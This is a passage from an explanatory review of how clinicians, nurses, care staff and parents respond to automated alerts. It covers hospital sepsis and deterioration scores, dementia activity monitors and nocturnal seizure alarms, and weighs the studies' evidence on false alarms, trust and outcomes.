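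Some physicians reported watching the patient more closely or ordering tests sooner after an alert, even when they doubted the model. Others worried that they could be sued if they declined to treat a patient who later developed sepsis, and that worry might lead a physician to order antibiotics without trusting the alert.

The nurses rarely pressed the physicians. One said they never argued with a physician who wasn't worried about sepsis, because the physician knew the patient and the nurse was only "looking at a computer screen". Another thought that urging a physician to start antibiotics would be poorly received, since the two teams didn't know each other. So a nurse's trust in the model could lead to treatment only if the physician agreed.

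All of this comes from 15 volunteers describing their own behaviour. Sandhu did not count how many alerts led to a call or how many calls changed a patient's treatment. Several of the study's authors were inventors of the model, which Duke licensed to the company Cohere Med.

After the interviews, Duke stopped requiring nurses to call about patients for whom the physician had clearly ruled out sepsis or already started treatment. There doesn't appear to be a published study of whether Sepsis Watch led to faster treatment or fewer deaths, or whether physicians' trust grew once the unnecessary calls stopped.

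Duke has since introduced a different system for detecting general deterioration on its intermediate-care units. It went live in May 2025 and automatically notifies the charge nurse on the hospital's response team, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation.

### Alerts that go straight to the response team

The New Jersey hospitals belong to RWJBarnabas Health and use the Epic Deterioration Index, a score from 0 to 100 that comes with Epic's electronic records. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes from 31 data items, such as vital signs, laboratory results and nursing assessments (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*). When the score reaches about 60, the software messages the rapid response team's phones. It sends no message if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has triggered a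 rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

The hospitals chose to alert the response team rather than the patient's own nurse or physician to reduce the burden on ward staff and avoid delays, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*. The group began a pilot at its main hospital in May 2023, tested the alerts at three more hospitals later that year, and introduced them across the group in March 2024.

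Nahass, Hanna and colleagues published an evaluation in *NEJM AI* in 2026 that covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals (RWJBarnabas Health, 2026). Staff activated the rapid response team in 25.3% of high-risk hospital stays before the alerts and 37.5% afterwards. The death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, while transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

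Even with automatic alerts, more than six in ten high-risk stays had no activation. In some, the rules may have blocked the message. In others, the team may have reviewed the patient's record and decided that a visit was unnecessary. The team could still decide not to act on an alert, although a ward nurse could no longer stop it from reaching them.

### Did the alerts reduce deaths?

The drop in deaths is large, but a before-and-after comparison can't show what caused it. The later patients may have been less ill to begin with. The raw figures amount to a 24% reduction in the odds of death, while the published reduction, adjusted for patients' risk, is 18%, so recorded differences between the patients seem to explain part of the drop. Unrecorded differences could explain more of it.

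The hospitals also made other changes alongside the alerts. Andy Anderson, the group's chief medical and quality officer and a co-author of the study, told Southwick (2026), in *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker*, that the project led the hospitals to standardise their rapid response teams and make sure a full team was available around the clock. Better staffing could save lives without any new software. The group was also still moving its hospitals to Epic's records when the alerts began. RWJBarnabas Health attributes the result to a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and messages to the team.

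The extra activations alone are unlikely to explain the result. An 18% reduction in the odds of death would lower the death rate from 23.1% to about 19.8%, or 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 patients. Activations rose by 12.2 per 100 stays, so they would have had to prevent about one death for every four extra visits to account for the whole reduction. Even if the visits prevented every death among the patients visited, those patients would need to have had a 27% risk of death, which is above the average for the high-risk group. Earlier visits to patients who would have had an activation anyway may have helped, and so may the other changes.

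Nobody knows how many transfers to intensive care there would have been without the alerts, so the results don't prove that earlier evaluation prevents unnecessary transfers, although Pennic's article says they do. Earlier research on rapid response teams is also a reason for caution, because the improvements in before-and-after studies were about as large as those in a randomised trial's control hospitals, which had not introduced a team.

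Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, found a similar pattern in two ward areas of a British hospital. After software began relaying abnormal vital signs to the response team, notifications rose from 405 to 524 and deaths fell from 173 to 147, although there were slightly more patients. This study also compared periods before and after the change, so it adds little evidence that the alerts caused the improvement.

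Studies with stronger designs have less consistent results. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* tested alerts on 571 patients in eight medical units at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis. Software sent the alerts to the response team for some patients and hid them for others. Since the same hospital treated both groups at the same time, changes in staffing or training should have affected them equally. The rates of transfer to intensive care were almost identical, at 17.8% with the alerts and 18.2% without. But the trial was small. If the groups were about equal in size, the result is compatible with the alerts doing anything from cutting the odds of transfer by a third to raising them by half.

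*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* studied the same Epic score on four general medical units at Stanford. It compared patients whose scores were just above the alert threshold with those just below it. The two groups should be about equally ill, so a sudden difference at the threshold probably comes from the alert and the staff's response. Each alert prompted a nurse and a physician to review the patient together. The Hospitalist reports that the rate of escalations was 10.4 percentage points lower with the alerts, but that deaths did not fall. Escalations included calls to the rapid response team, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests. Fewer calls were therefore part of the benefit at Stanford, while in New Jersey more calls were a sign that the alerts were working. A hospital needs to decide which effect it expects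 before it can judge an alert by the number of calls.

The New Jersey group could have learned more from its rollout by randomizing the order in which its hospitals switched on the alerts. It could then have compared hospitals with and without alerts in the same months. To separate the effect of the alerts from that of the training and staffing, it would also have needed to hide the alerts for some patients, as the St Louis trial did.

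### A response team can lose trust too

Sending alerts to a response team concentrates them on far fewer people. TREWS clinicians entered an average of about 14 evaluations each in up to two years. Duke's new deterioration system sends 8.7 notifications a day to the charge nurse, so whoever holds that post gets that many in less than two days. Seeing so many alerts could help a nurse learn which are usually true, especially if the nurse goes to the bedside and sees what is wrong, but it could also cause fatigue much sooner.

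Losing the team's trust would also do more damage than losing one ward physician's. A physician who stops believing a sepsis alert may miss sepsis in her own patients, but if a charge nurse stops believing a deterioration alert, patients on every unit it covers could wait longer for help. A hospital that uses such alerts therefore has more reason to track how quickly the team responds and how often it finds a patient who needs treatment.

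False calls also take up the team's time. If each of Duke's notifications took 20 minutes to deal with, they would occupy nearly three hours of every day. By mid-April 2026, the system had sent 3,966 notifications about 1,437 hospital stays, or nearly three per stay, so the team may spend some of that time on patients it has already assessed. Anderson told Southwick that too many rapid responses distract staff and create unnecessary work. The New Jersey hospitals had reduced the alerts' sensitivity during testing for this reason, so the alerts presumably now miss some patients they would have caught.

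An evaluation limited to high-risk patients could miss harm that these calls cause to other patients. A team may be examining someone with a false alert when another patient collapses. If the second patient never had a high score, any resulting harm would not appear in the death rate for high-risk patients.

Direct alerts could also change what ward nurses do when there is no alert. *The fifth vital sign* found that a nurse's worry about a patient predicts deterioration within 24 hours, and notes that warning scores mostly leave out such subjective judgements. A worried nurse can still call the team when the score is low, but she may wait if she comes to assume that the software will call whenever a patient needs help. That would be reliance in the narrow sense, and it could not be detected by counting automatic alerts.

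### Should nurses be able to decline an alert?

Some critics object to alerts that tell nurses where to go. *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report from the AI Now Institute (Wells and Park, 2026), describes a fictional nurse, Susan, whose day combines the experiences of real nurses. She has just entered one patient's room when a "virtual nurse", whose name and location she never learns, sends an alert telling her to check on another patient who is at risk of falling. Wells and Park argue that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested AI tools without guidance on who is responsible for the tools' errors. They also argue that the tools should be judged on more than technical accuracy, because they change what nurses do and who has power over their work.

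Susan's story can't show how common such instructions are or what happens to a nurse who refuses one. But it illustrates why discretion matters, because the software may have no information about the patient the nurse would have to leave, who could be struggling to breathe.

Nurses find it harder to use this discretion when responsibility is unclear. A nurse's decision to decline an alert is recorded, and she may be blamed if the patient then falls. If she responds and something happens to the patient she left, the alert may not be mentioned. She therefore has a reason to comply whatever she thinks of the alert, much like the Duke physicians who feared being sued.

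Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, makes a narrower criticism in an interview with Hagland (2026), *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*. He says that companies develop some clinical tools without nurses' input, and that the tools may add to nurses' work without solving a problem they have. He is still enthusiastic about early warnings for sepsis. A model can connect a slowly rising heart rate with a borderline fever and an old wound infection that the patient forgot to mention.

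The main reply to the critics is that patients may do better. The best evidence comes from a trial, summarised in NEJM Journal Watch, of a warning system that analyses nurses' own notes and observations. The researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use the system or not. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in the units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Because the trial compared whole units, its result includes any harm to patients whom nurses left in order to answer an alert.

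That result is a good reason to use early warnings, but it doesn't settle whether nurses should be free to decline them. The trial compared having the system with not having it, whereas testing discretion would require comparing mandatory alerts with ones nurses can refuse. The New Jersey hospitals also achieved their lower death rate without taking decisions away from staff. Anderson says the doctor and nurse make the final decision, and the group adopted a formal guideline that AI should support physicians' judgement, not replace it. As Becker's Hospital Review describes it, the guideline mentions only physicians, the kind of omission Goettl complains about.

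A hospital could let nurses decline alerts and pass the declined ones to the rapid response team. A nurse could then stay with a patient who needs her while someone else checks the other patient for deterioration. If she also gave a brief reason for declining, the hospital could tell whether she doubted the alert or believed it but couldn't leave. More accurate alerts might help with doubt, but the hospital would need more staff to help nurses who can't leave.

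## Activity alerts for dementia carers and care staff

A family carer who can't answer an alert often has nobody to pass it to, whereas a hospital nurse's alert can go to someone else. *Remote activity monitoring for family caregivers of persons living with dementia* (Gaugler, Zmora and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial at the University of Minnesota that tested whether alerts helped family carers. The trial followed 179 people for 18 months, each the main carer of a relative who lived at home with Alzheimer's disease or another dementia.

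### How the system raised an alert

The researchers first worked with the company HealthSense, later GreatCall, according to *Outcomes of remote activity monitoring for persons living with dementia* (2022), a letter about the trial. Setting up the system took several steps:

1. A technology specialist asked the family what it needed and decided where to put motion sensors, for example on the front door, bed, refrigerator door and toilet.
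2. Software analysed the sensor data and worked out the relative's usual pattern of activity.
3. The carer chose which events to hear about, such as the relative getting out of bed at night or staying too long in the bathroom.
4. When one of these occurred, the system contacted the carer by phone or email.

The relative could also raise an alert with an emergency necklace, and the carer could view activity summaries on a website. No nurse or call centre reviewed the alerts. Other trials have used a care manager to interpret the data, but Gaugler and colleagues wanted to see what families would do with the system on their own.

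Software that learns a person's routine can treat the same event differently in different homes. Three trips to the bathroom in a night may be normal for one man and a sign of infection in another. Dementia complicates this because the routine changes as the disease progresses. During a slow decline, software that never updates its baseline will produce more and more alerts, while software that updates constantly may treat the decline as normal.

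### No measurable relief for carers

Gaugler and colleagues randomly assigned 88 carers to receive the system and 91 to receive monthly phone calls from research staff instead. Carers completed surveys at the start and after 6, 12 and 18 months. The researchers expected the system to increase carers' self-efficacy (their confidence in handling particular caring tasks) and sense of competence, and to reduce their distress.

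In the trial's final analysis, the two groups did not differ significantly in changes in carers' role overload (exhaustion from caring), role captivity (feeling trapped in the role) or depressive symptoms. Scores for self-efficacy and competence varied too little over time to include, so the trial did not properly test whether alerts made carers feel more capable. An earlier six-month analysis had found gains in competence among carers whose relatives had milder cognitive impairment, and in self-efficacy among those whose relatives had difficulty getting around the home. The full trial could not check whether those gains lasted.

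The trial could also have missed small benefits. A simple comparison of two groups this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.42 standard deviations, and a much lower chance of detecting a difference half that size. However, Gaugler and colleagues note that ATTILA, another randomised trial of monitoring technology for people with dementia, had similar results.

The system had no clearer effect among carers who lived apart from their relative, which suggests that redundant alerts don't explain the lack of a clear effect overall. The alerts may have been redundant for some of the 59% of carers with the system who lived with their relative. For example, a wife who wakes when her husband gets out of bed doesn't need a phone call about it.

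The people with dementia may have benefited even though their carers felt no better. In *A Mixed-Methods, Randomized, Controlled Evaluation of Remote Activity Monitoring*, Gaugler, Rosebush and colleagues (2022) report that those who were monitored had lower odds of an emergency department visit and fell less often. These results need confirmation because the researchers tested several outcomes, the result for falls was only borderline significant, and the surveys relied on carers who knew whether they had the system. If the effect is real, some carers probably acted on what the sensors showed without becoming less distressed.

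In two randomised trials at the University of California, Berkeley, anxiety fell over the first three months among carers who received the most sensors and were able to respond to the alerts, according to McKnight's Senior Living. But carers who can respond may differ from those who can't, for instance by having more free time, so the alerts may not explain the whole improvement.

### Why some families found the system useful

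At the end of the Minnesota trial, the researchers interviewed 30 carers from the group that had the system. They invited 15 who had rated it highly and 15 who had rated it poorly, so the interviews help explain both opinions but can't show how common each was.

Much of the difference came from families' circumstances and had little to do with whether carers believed the alerts. One woman, who visited her mother daily as the disease advanced, needed the activity summaries less but found the alerts more useful than before. Another found the system unhelpful because her relative didn't wander and his condition had worsened in ways she hadn't expected. Several families needed the system less after a carer retired or lost a job, a son moved in, or the relative moved to assisted living.

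Some carers valued the data more than the alerts. One man used the sensors' record of broken nights to persuade a doctor to address his relative's sleep problems. A woman saw from the data that her relative slept longer after a change of medication.

Technical support also mattered. One man was overwhelmed by calls at first because he didn't know which button to press, but he relaxed once he had learned which one and changed the settings. A woman who found the system too difficult gave up and stopped asking for help because she felt she should have been able to work it out herself.

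Carers who came to trust the system said they did so through experience. One daughter spent her first nights logged in, watching her father's movements on a screen. "I just needed to know that it was working at the beginning," she wrote. Later she slept while the system monitored him. This is learned trust, and it led to reliance in the narrow sense that she stopped checking when there was no alert. Another woman said the system gave her family the confidence to let their relative live alone for longer than they otherwise might have.

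Silence had the opposite effect on an 88-year-old carer, who lost confidence in the system after hearing nothing from it during trips of three or four days to a lake, or when she spent six days in hospital after a heart attack. The system may have been broken, or nobody may have set an alert for those situations. A carer who hears nothing can't distinguish either problem from a week in which all is well.

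About a year into the trial, staff discovered that families often hadn't reported malfunctions, so they began phoning them every month to check. One carer said after 18 months that she had never received an alert and might need a refresher course.

Older technology has the same weakness. Puaschitz, Jacobsen and colleagues studied push-button alarms for people with dementia in Norway (*Access to, use of, and experiences with social alarms*, 2023). In interviews, about half of the people with dementia did not know they had an alarm, and one couple's was hanging on the living-room wall. Their children could easily have taken the lack of calls to mean that nothing was wrong.

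### Did more alerts lead to better ratings?

Carers who answered the trial's 22-item review of the system rated it fairly well, with an average of 3.76 out of 5 at both six and 18 months. At 18 months, they rated the helpfulness of the alerts 4.23. But of the 88 carers who had received the system, 66 answered at six months and 42 at 18 months. If the 46 who didn't answer at 18 months had rated the alerts' helpfulness at 2, the average for all 88 would have been about 3.1.

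Two analyses appear to disagree on whether the number of alerts is related to carers' opinions of the system. Zmora, Finlay and colleagues (2019), in *Caregiver Responses to Remote Activity Monitor Alerts of Persons with Dementia*, studied 62 carers over their first six months with the system. Alerts became less frequent, and their number was not associated with changes in how usable carers found the system, or with carers' self-efficacy, competence or distress. *Dementia caregivers' experiences and reactions to remote activity monitoring system alerts* (2021), a later article from the trial, found that carers who received more alerts in the first month gave the system modestly better reviews.

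Both results could be correct, because the later one concerns only alerts in the first month. Early alerts might improve carers' first impression while later ones annoy them, and the two effects could cancel out over six months. The earlier analysis could also have missed a modest association. With 62 people, it had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.35, but would probably have missed one of 0.2.

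The link could also be a coincidence. If researchers tested each of the six months separately and there was no real link in any of them, there would be about a 26% chance of at least one significant result. Another group of carers would have to show the same pattern before designers could rely on it.

If the link is real, one explanation is that early alerts show that the system works. Suppose a family thinks there is a 90% chance that its new system is working, and expects a working system to send about one alert a week. After four weeks without an alert, that chance should fall to 14%. Even a false alarm would have shown that at least one sensor was on and messages were getting through. If the family expected an alert only every six weeks, the same four weeks of silence would lower the chance to 82%. A scheduled test message could provide the same reassurance without a false alarm.

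The number of alerts may instead reflect which families were already keen on the system. Carers chose what to receive alerts about, so those who expected more from the system may have asked for more alerts. Families whose relatives wandered every night would also have received more alerts and had more reason to value them. Families who never got the system working would have received few or none and rated it badly. Sending every family more alerts in the first month might therefore not improve ratings.

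The fall in alerts over six months is just as hard to interpret. Carers learned to move sensors that caused false alarms and to switch off alerts they didn't want, and a fall for those reasons would be an improvement. But alerts also stop when a sensor breaks or someone unplugs it, as one carer's relative did.

### False alarms at night

Of the comments Zmora and colleagues analysed, 28% were positive, 34% neutral or mixed, and 38% negative. Carers who liked the system mentioned early warning of health problems and peace of mind. Complaints included false alarms, alerts triggered by accident, and lost sleep.

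A false alarm that wakes a carer at home does more harm than the five-minute walk in the earlier fall-sensor example, because the carer loses sleep. A night worker in a care home is awake anyway and goes home at the end of the shift, but a wife who gets up three times for nothing still has to look after her husband the next day. Each alert might be worth answering on its own, but answering all of them could leave her too tired to care for him safely.

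The man who had been overwhelmed by calls blocked them between midnight and six in the morning and received emails instead. This let him sleep, but he probably would not see a message about his relative leaving bed until the morning. He may have trusted the alerts completely and blocked the calls only because he needed to sleep.

### An assisted-living home where alerts didn't reach the nurses

Paid staff can miss alerts for reasons unrelated to trust, as Jahnke, Riedel and colleagues (2021) found in *Social practices of nurse care coordination using sensor technologies*. They studied an assisted-living home in the American Midwest where 33 of the 60 residents had active sensors in their apartments. University researchers had been developing the alert system there since 2005.

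Motion sensors tracked activity, bed sensors measured pulse, breathing and restlessness, and depth sensors detected falls and changes in walking. The system emailed staff about possible changes in health. For a suspected fall, it texted or emailed them a short video showing the resident only as a silhouette. The developers expected staff to watch the video and dismiss the alert if it showed a dog or a falling blanket.

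This arrangement broke down after a private company took over management of the clinical staff from the university. Nobody replaced the person who had coordinated between the home and the developers, and use of the system fell. Jahnke and colleagues interviewed five staff members, four of whom had worked there for less than six months, and then presented the findings to six of the developers.

Work phones were one of the main problems. The older ones received alerts as text messages, but their batteries ran down quickly, so staff chose newer phones at the start of a shift. The newer phones received alerts only by email. Nurses rarely had time to search their inboxes, so they seldom saw the videos that would have let them rule out a false alarm. The system also sent health alerts to special tablets, which the nurses either didn't know about or found inconvenient.

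The nurses developed their own routine, which relied more on pagers linked to the residents' call buttons. This surprised the developers, one of whom asked, "They're not even looking at the phone?" The pagers don't help when a resident is unconscious or too confused to press the button.

Another misunderstanding concerned the feedback form. Staff filled it in after alerts because they thought the developers would use it to stop false ones, but the developers had intended it as a record of residents' health and rarely read it. One member of staff complained that they kept getting the same alerts despite sending feedback.

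All five interviewees mentioned false fall alerts, which they blamed on pets, blankets and laundry. One said that "nine out of ten times they are not real". Another said that eight in ten falls happened in the bathroom, where the sensors didn't detect them. Jahnke and colleagues conclude that false alarms and missed falls both made the nurses distrust the system.

The two estimates are hard to reconcile. The home received four or five fall alerts a day, so if one in ten was real, the sensors detected a fall about every two days. If they missed eight in ten falls, the 33 residents must have fallen more than twice a day in total, or about once every two weeks each. The nursing-home average mentioned earlier is one fall per resident every 215 days. Most likely, far fewer than one alert in ten was real, or the sensors missed a smaller share of falls than the nurse thought.

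The developers didn't think there were many false alerts. Jahnke and colleagues argue that what each group experienced matters more than which was right. That is reasonable for explaining the nurses' behaviour, but anyone deciding whether to improve the detector or replace the phones needs to know how many alerts were false, and the saved videos could have helped to answer that. Three of the study's five authors also hold patents on the sensor technology, and two of them own small stakes in the company that licensed it, which is another reason to count the false alerts rather than rely on either group's impression.

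The staff credited the system with revealing urinary infections in residents who couldn't describe their symptoms, and one said that residents tended to fall within three weeks of an alert about their walking. But a nurse could value the alerts and still fail to respond to one because she had picked up the wrong phone. She would have had this problem even if she trusted the alerts more, and a trust questionnaire would not have detected it.

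### What the studies did not record

Neither the Minnesota trial nor the assisted-living study measured trust with a validated scale. The trial's review of the system had questions about acceptability and usefulness, but trust came up only in interviews and written comments. Neither study reported how many alerts were true, so we can't tell whether the carers who trusted the system trusted it too much.

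They also didn't record whether someone acted on each alert, as the simulated retirement village study did. Gaugler and colleagues say that many carers switched off the sensors or did not change their care in response to alerts. Carers' belief that alerts had prevented crises averaged 3.74 out of 5, but that rating doesn't show which alerts they acted on.

*Acceptability Among Community Healthcare Nurses of Intelligent Wireless Sensor-system Technology* reports how 17 community nurses judged 608 alerts from sensors in older people's homes. They found 55% irrelevant and 23% directly useful, while another 15% called for an extra phone call or visit. But these are judgements of the alerts' value, and an irrelevant alert may still have taken up the nurse's time.

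*Postimplementation Evaluation in Assisted Living Facilities of an eHealth Medical Device* reports how staff in France responded to a system that predicts hospital admissions. Staff intervened after 46 of 92 alerts. Residents went to hospital after 4 of those 46 alerts, compared with 25 of the 46 alerts where nobody intervened. This doesn't prove that the interventions prevented admissions, because some residents may have become ill too quickly for anyone to intervene. The study does not explain why staff did not intervene after half of the alerts.

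Fowler-Davis, Barnett and Kelley (2020), in *Potential for digital monitoring to enhance wellbeing at home*, recorded how family carers classified each alert from a smart plug. The plug was usually attached to the kettle of someone with dementia who lived alone, and it sent an alert if the person hadn't used the kettle by a certain time. Over four months, 30 families received 266 alerts. Carers said that 215 needed no action, 46 were false and 5 needed action, though none was an emergency.

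Fewer than 2% of the alerts needed action, yet 18 of the 30 carers reported less burden at the end of the study. The study had no control group, so other changes in the carers' lives could explain this. But carers said they relaxed each morning once the usual time had passed without an alert, and that they checked on their relative less. The main benefit for them was that they could take the absence of an alert to mean their relative was fine.

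### How far newer systems have changed

The Minnesota researchers recruited families between 2014 and 2018, but many current systems work in broadly the same way, using sensors to track movement and software to send an alert when the pattern changes. However, the low-cost system in *A Community-in-the-Loop Approach to Smart Home Monitoring for Aging in Place* can alert community health workers and nurses as well as the family. Better software could reduce false alarms from pets and blankets, but it would not help carers get more sleep or find emails more easily.

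In *Caregivers' Phase-Specific Roles in Integrating Digital Technologies in Chinese Nursing Homes*, Chang and Wang (2026) show how staff deal with a newer AI system. They observed two nursing homes for six months and interviewed 30 care workers. The system combined motion sensors, pressure mats, wearable trackers and microphones, and ranked its alerts by urgency. Staff could change its settings, which made it easier to adapt than the system in the American home.

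The workers used this freedom extensively. One spent two nights adjusting a pressure mat because a resident's Parkinson's tremors kept setting it off. Others suspended bed-exit alerts for residents who paced at night and checked on them in person instead. They also tested the system themselves. After hearing a claim that it never gave false alarms, one worker dropped a weighted pillow from different heights to see whether it would detect a fall.

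False alarms were frequent at first. After the system had run smoothly for two weeks, a junior worker and her colleague were still doing the manual room checks they had begun while it was unreliable. She said they "couldn't just trust it" because a resident might fall without setting off an alarm.

Her caution was justified, because a drop in false alarms reveals little about how many falls the system misses. A home with 100 residents would have about six falls in two weeks at the average nursing-home rate. Even if the system detected all six, the 95% confidence limit would still allow a long-run miss rate of up to 39%. To rule out a miss rate above 10% with the same confidence, staff would need to continue manual checks for about two months and see the system detect 29 falls in a row.

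## Night-time seizure alarms for parents

Like family carers who get activity alerts at night, parents who doubt a seizure alarm have to give up sleep to check. The most dangerous night-time seizures are tonic-clonic ones, in which a child loses consciousness, stiffens and jerks. Most stop by themselves, but some cause injuries, and occasionally one is followed by sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP), which kills about 1 in 1,000 children with epilepsy each year.

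An alarm can help only if someone responds quickly. Dutch guidelines recommend a detector when someone can respond within five minutes, according to *De wetenschappelijke onderbouwing van de NightWatch* (M'Rabet, Lazeron and colleagues, 2025). In that document, an epilepsy charity and three neurologists argue for insurance cover.

### How a body signal becomes an alarm

NightWatch is a Dutch armband that children wear in bed. A light sensor measures the pulse, and an accelerometer measures movement. The armband triggers an alarm at a base station when the heart rate rises rapidly or becomes very high, or when the arm keeps moving rhythmically. If the pulse signal is poor, the software uses movement alone, and a separate technical alarm prompts the parent to reposition the armband.

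The Empatica Embrace, another company's wearable, tracks both movement and electrodermal activity, which is the change in the skin's electrical properties that comes with sweating. *Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Wearable Devices in Pediatric Clinical Care* describes a trial with 85 young patients in which it detected 92% of seizures and gave fewer than two false alarms a day. *The future of epilepsy care in the United Kingdom* reports that only about 15% of alerts from devices like the Embrace2 are true, and that brushing teeth or cycling can set the devices off. Parents can easily dismiss these false alarms during the day, but at night they have to go and check on the child.

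Knowing which signals triggered an alarm would help parents judge whether it is true. In the main home trial of NightWatch, more than one signal triggered 27% of the true alarms and 8% of the false ones. About half of the alarms triggered by more than one signal were true, compared with 19% of those triggered by a single signal.

### Two months with NightWatch

*Multimodal nocturnal seizure detection in children with epilepsy* (van Westrhenen, Lazeron and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of 53 children aged 4 to 16 who had been having at least one major seizure a week at night. Major seizures included tonic-clonic seizures and several other types with strong movements. The families spent two months without a detector and then two months with one called NightWatch, while a camera filmed the child's bed. Nurses classified each event from the video without seeing the sensor data.

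Over 2,310 nights, NightWatch detected 492 of 552 major seizures (89%) and gave 1,642 false alarms, or 0.7 per night. A few children accounted for many of these. The median rate was 0.04 false alarms per hour, which is about one every two nights. At that rate, and with 89% of seizures detected, a family would hear roughly this many alarms in 30 nights:

| Major seizures | True alarms | False alarms | Missed seizures | Share of alarms that are true |
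|---|---|---|---|---|
| One a month | 0.9 | 15 | 0.1 | 6% |
| One a week | 4 | 15 | 0.5 | 21% |
| One a night | 27 | 15 | 3 | 65% |

Real families differed much more than the table suggests. Some had no false alarms, while one had 0.53 per hour, or about 190 a month. Children with learning disabilities had a median of 0.05 false alarms per hour, compared with 0.02 for the others. Of the 51 children whose nights the researchers could analyse, 19 had no major seizure during the two months with NightWatch, so every alarm their parents heard counted as false.

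A parent might not consider all of these alarms false, because minor seizures caused 469 of them. Counting those as true would raise the share of true alarms in the trial from 23% to 45%. Two parents could therefore judge the same device very differently if one wants to know about every seizure and the other only about dangerous ones.

Carers' average stress score fell from 8.0 to 7.1 on a 13-point scale, where 7 or more indicates high stress. Their sleep and quality of life did not change significantly. The fall in stress is weak evidence that the alarms helped, because there was no control group, only about half of the carers completed the stress questionnaire both times, and doctors raised the dose of epilepsy medication for 15 children during the trial.

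The published results for each child suggest that fewer seizures may explain part of the improvement. Among carers who answered both times, stress fell by an average of 1.2 points in the nine families whose child had no major seizure while using NightWatch, and by 0.5 points in the 18 whose child had at least one. Stress rose in only two of the nine, and those two had the highest false-alarm rates in the group. The groups are too small to settle the question, but the results are consistent with the idea that a period without major seizures reduces stress and frequent false alarms increase it.

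### Which parents got up

The trial's cameras also recorded whether parents came. Bosch, Leijten and Thijs (2025), in *How often do caregivers attend their child when a seizure detection device*, reviewed the footage that followed 461 true alarms and 311 false ones, involving 31 children. They counted an alarm as attended if a parent approached the child within 15 minutes.

Parents went to their child after 64% of the true alarms. The median parent went after every true alarm but only half of the false ones. The 64% figure is lower than the median because parents went less often when their child had many seizures, and those children accounted for most of the alarms. Nine went after every alarm, true or false, and two never went.

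Parents could not tell from the alarm alone whether it was true, so they probably went to true alarms more often than false ones because of other evidence. Sounds from the seizure multiplied the odds of attending by 7.7. At those odds, a parent who goes to half of the silent seizures would go to 89% of the noisy ones. One mother in the trial's interviews did not want to keep NightWatch because her son always screamed during a seizure, and hearing him over the baby monitor brought her to him faster than the alarm did.

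The time of night also helps indicate whether an alarm is true. In *Temporal Divergence of True and False Alarms in Pediatric Nocturnal Seizure Monitoring*, Shahbakhti, Bosch and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,876 NightWatch alarms and found that 30% of the false ones came between six and nine in the morning, when children were probably waking up. Their figures imply that about 40% of alarms between nine and ten in the evening were true, compared with 12% between eight and nine in the morning. A parent who took morning alarms less seriously would be better calibrated than one who treated all alarms alike, but a parent who ignored every morning alarm would miss some seizures.

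The video can't show why a parent stayed away. Some may have slept through the alarm, and others may have looked at a camera or known from experience that the seizure would pass. The 15-minute limit may also make the responses look better than they were, because a parent who arrived after 12 minutes would count as attending but miss the five-minute target in the Dutch guidelines.

In *Nighttime monitoring devices used often by Dravet caregivers*, Bryson reports on a German survey of families affected by Dravet syndrome, a severe form of epilepsy. Most carers who monitored their child at night recalled averting a critical event. They may be right, but they can't know what would have happened if they hadn't intervened, and people probably remember the nights they arrived in time better than the nights they slept through an alarm.

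### Trust, tolerance and silence

In *Parental experiences and perspectives on the value of seizure detection* (van Westrhenen, de Lange and colleagues, 2021), 23 parents of 19 children in the trial described what the device meant to them. Many saw it as a backup that would let them fall asleep. One mother said it gave her peace immediately. She had not yet seen it detect one of her daughter's convulsive seizures, so her trust can't have come from the device's record. A father called it an extra support but said it did not suddenly relax the family or improve their sleep.

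Parents disagreed about whether false alarms or missed seizures were worse. One father said "rather 20 times too much than one seizure missed". Another would have accepted one false alarm a week, but found frequent beeping for nothing worse than a late alarm or none at all. A mother said false alarms didn't bother her because she trusted the device to sound during a seizure, so she trusted its silence more than its alarms.

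van Westrhenen, Wijnen and Thijs (2022), in *Parental preferences for seizure detection devices*, put the same choice to parents in an online survey. The most popular option, chosen by 29%, was a device that detects 80% of seizures and whose alarms are true half the time. Another 24% chose 90% detection with a third of alarms true. For every 100 seizures, the second device would catch 10 more but give about 100 more false alarms, so these parents were accepting roughly ten false alarms for each extra seizure detected. Going from 90% to 100% detection would have cost about 32 false alarms for each extra seizure. The father who would accept 20 would therefore also have chosen 90%.

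In the trial, NightWatch detected about as many seizures as that 90% option, but with about 300 false alarms per 100 seizures instead of 180. Parents whose children had fewer seizures tended to prefer higher sensitivity. Their choices may not predict what they would do when an alarm wakes them, because choosing a number on a screen doesn't interrupt their sleep.

Even parents who had an alarm often kept watch. A mother in *‘I Didn't Even Associate the Two Together at All’*, an interview study on sleep and epilepsy, said that with the camera and the alarm on, "we're still listening". Parents in the NightWatch interviews described sleeping with a hand on their daughter, spending the night on a couch beside a baby monitor, and going to check whether a quiet child was still breathing. They did not always make clear whether they were using the device at the time.

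These parents have reason to be cautious. If a child has one major seizure a week and the device detects 89% of them, it will miss one about every two months. An occasional check is unlikely to catch a missed seizure, because the seizure may last only a few minutes of a 12-hour night, whereas someone who has fallen may still be on the floor an hour later. Parents who don't want to assume that no alarm means no seizure therefore have to stay within earshot all night and lose much of the sleep the device was meant to restore.

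When parents in the Dutch trial were asked whether they wanted to keep using NightWatch, seven of the 22 who answered did, four were neutral and 11 did not. Of those 11, five said their child was having fewer seizures, three had too many false alarms, two found it too expensive and one cited skin irritation. Most of the 11 therefore had reasons other than distrust. M’Rabet and colleagues report that the device proved suitable for 90% of users in Germany after a 30-day trial. Insurers there widely pay for it, whereas the Dutch parents would have had to pay €750. The German users had presumably also sought out the device, so the higher German figure doesn't show that Germans trust it more.

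### What a blood test adds

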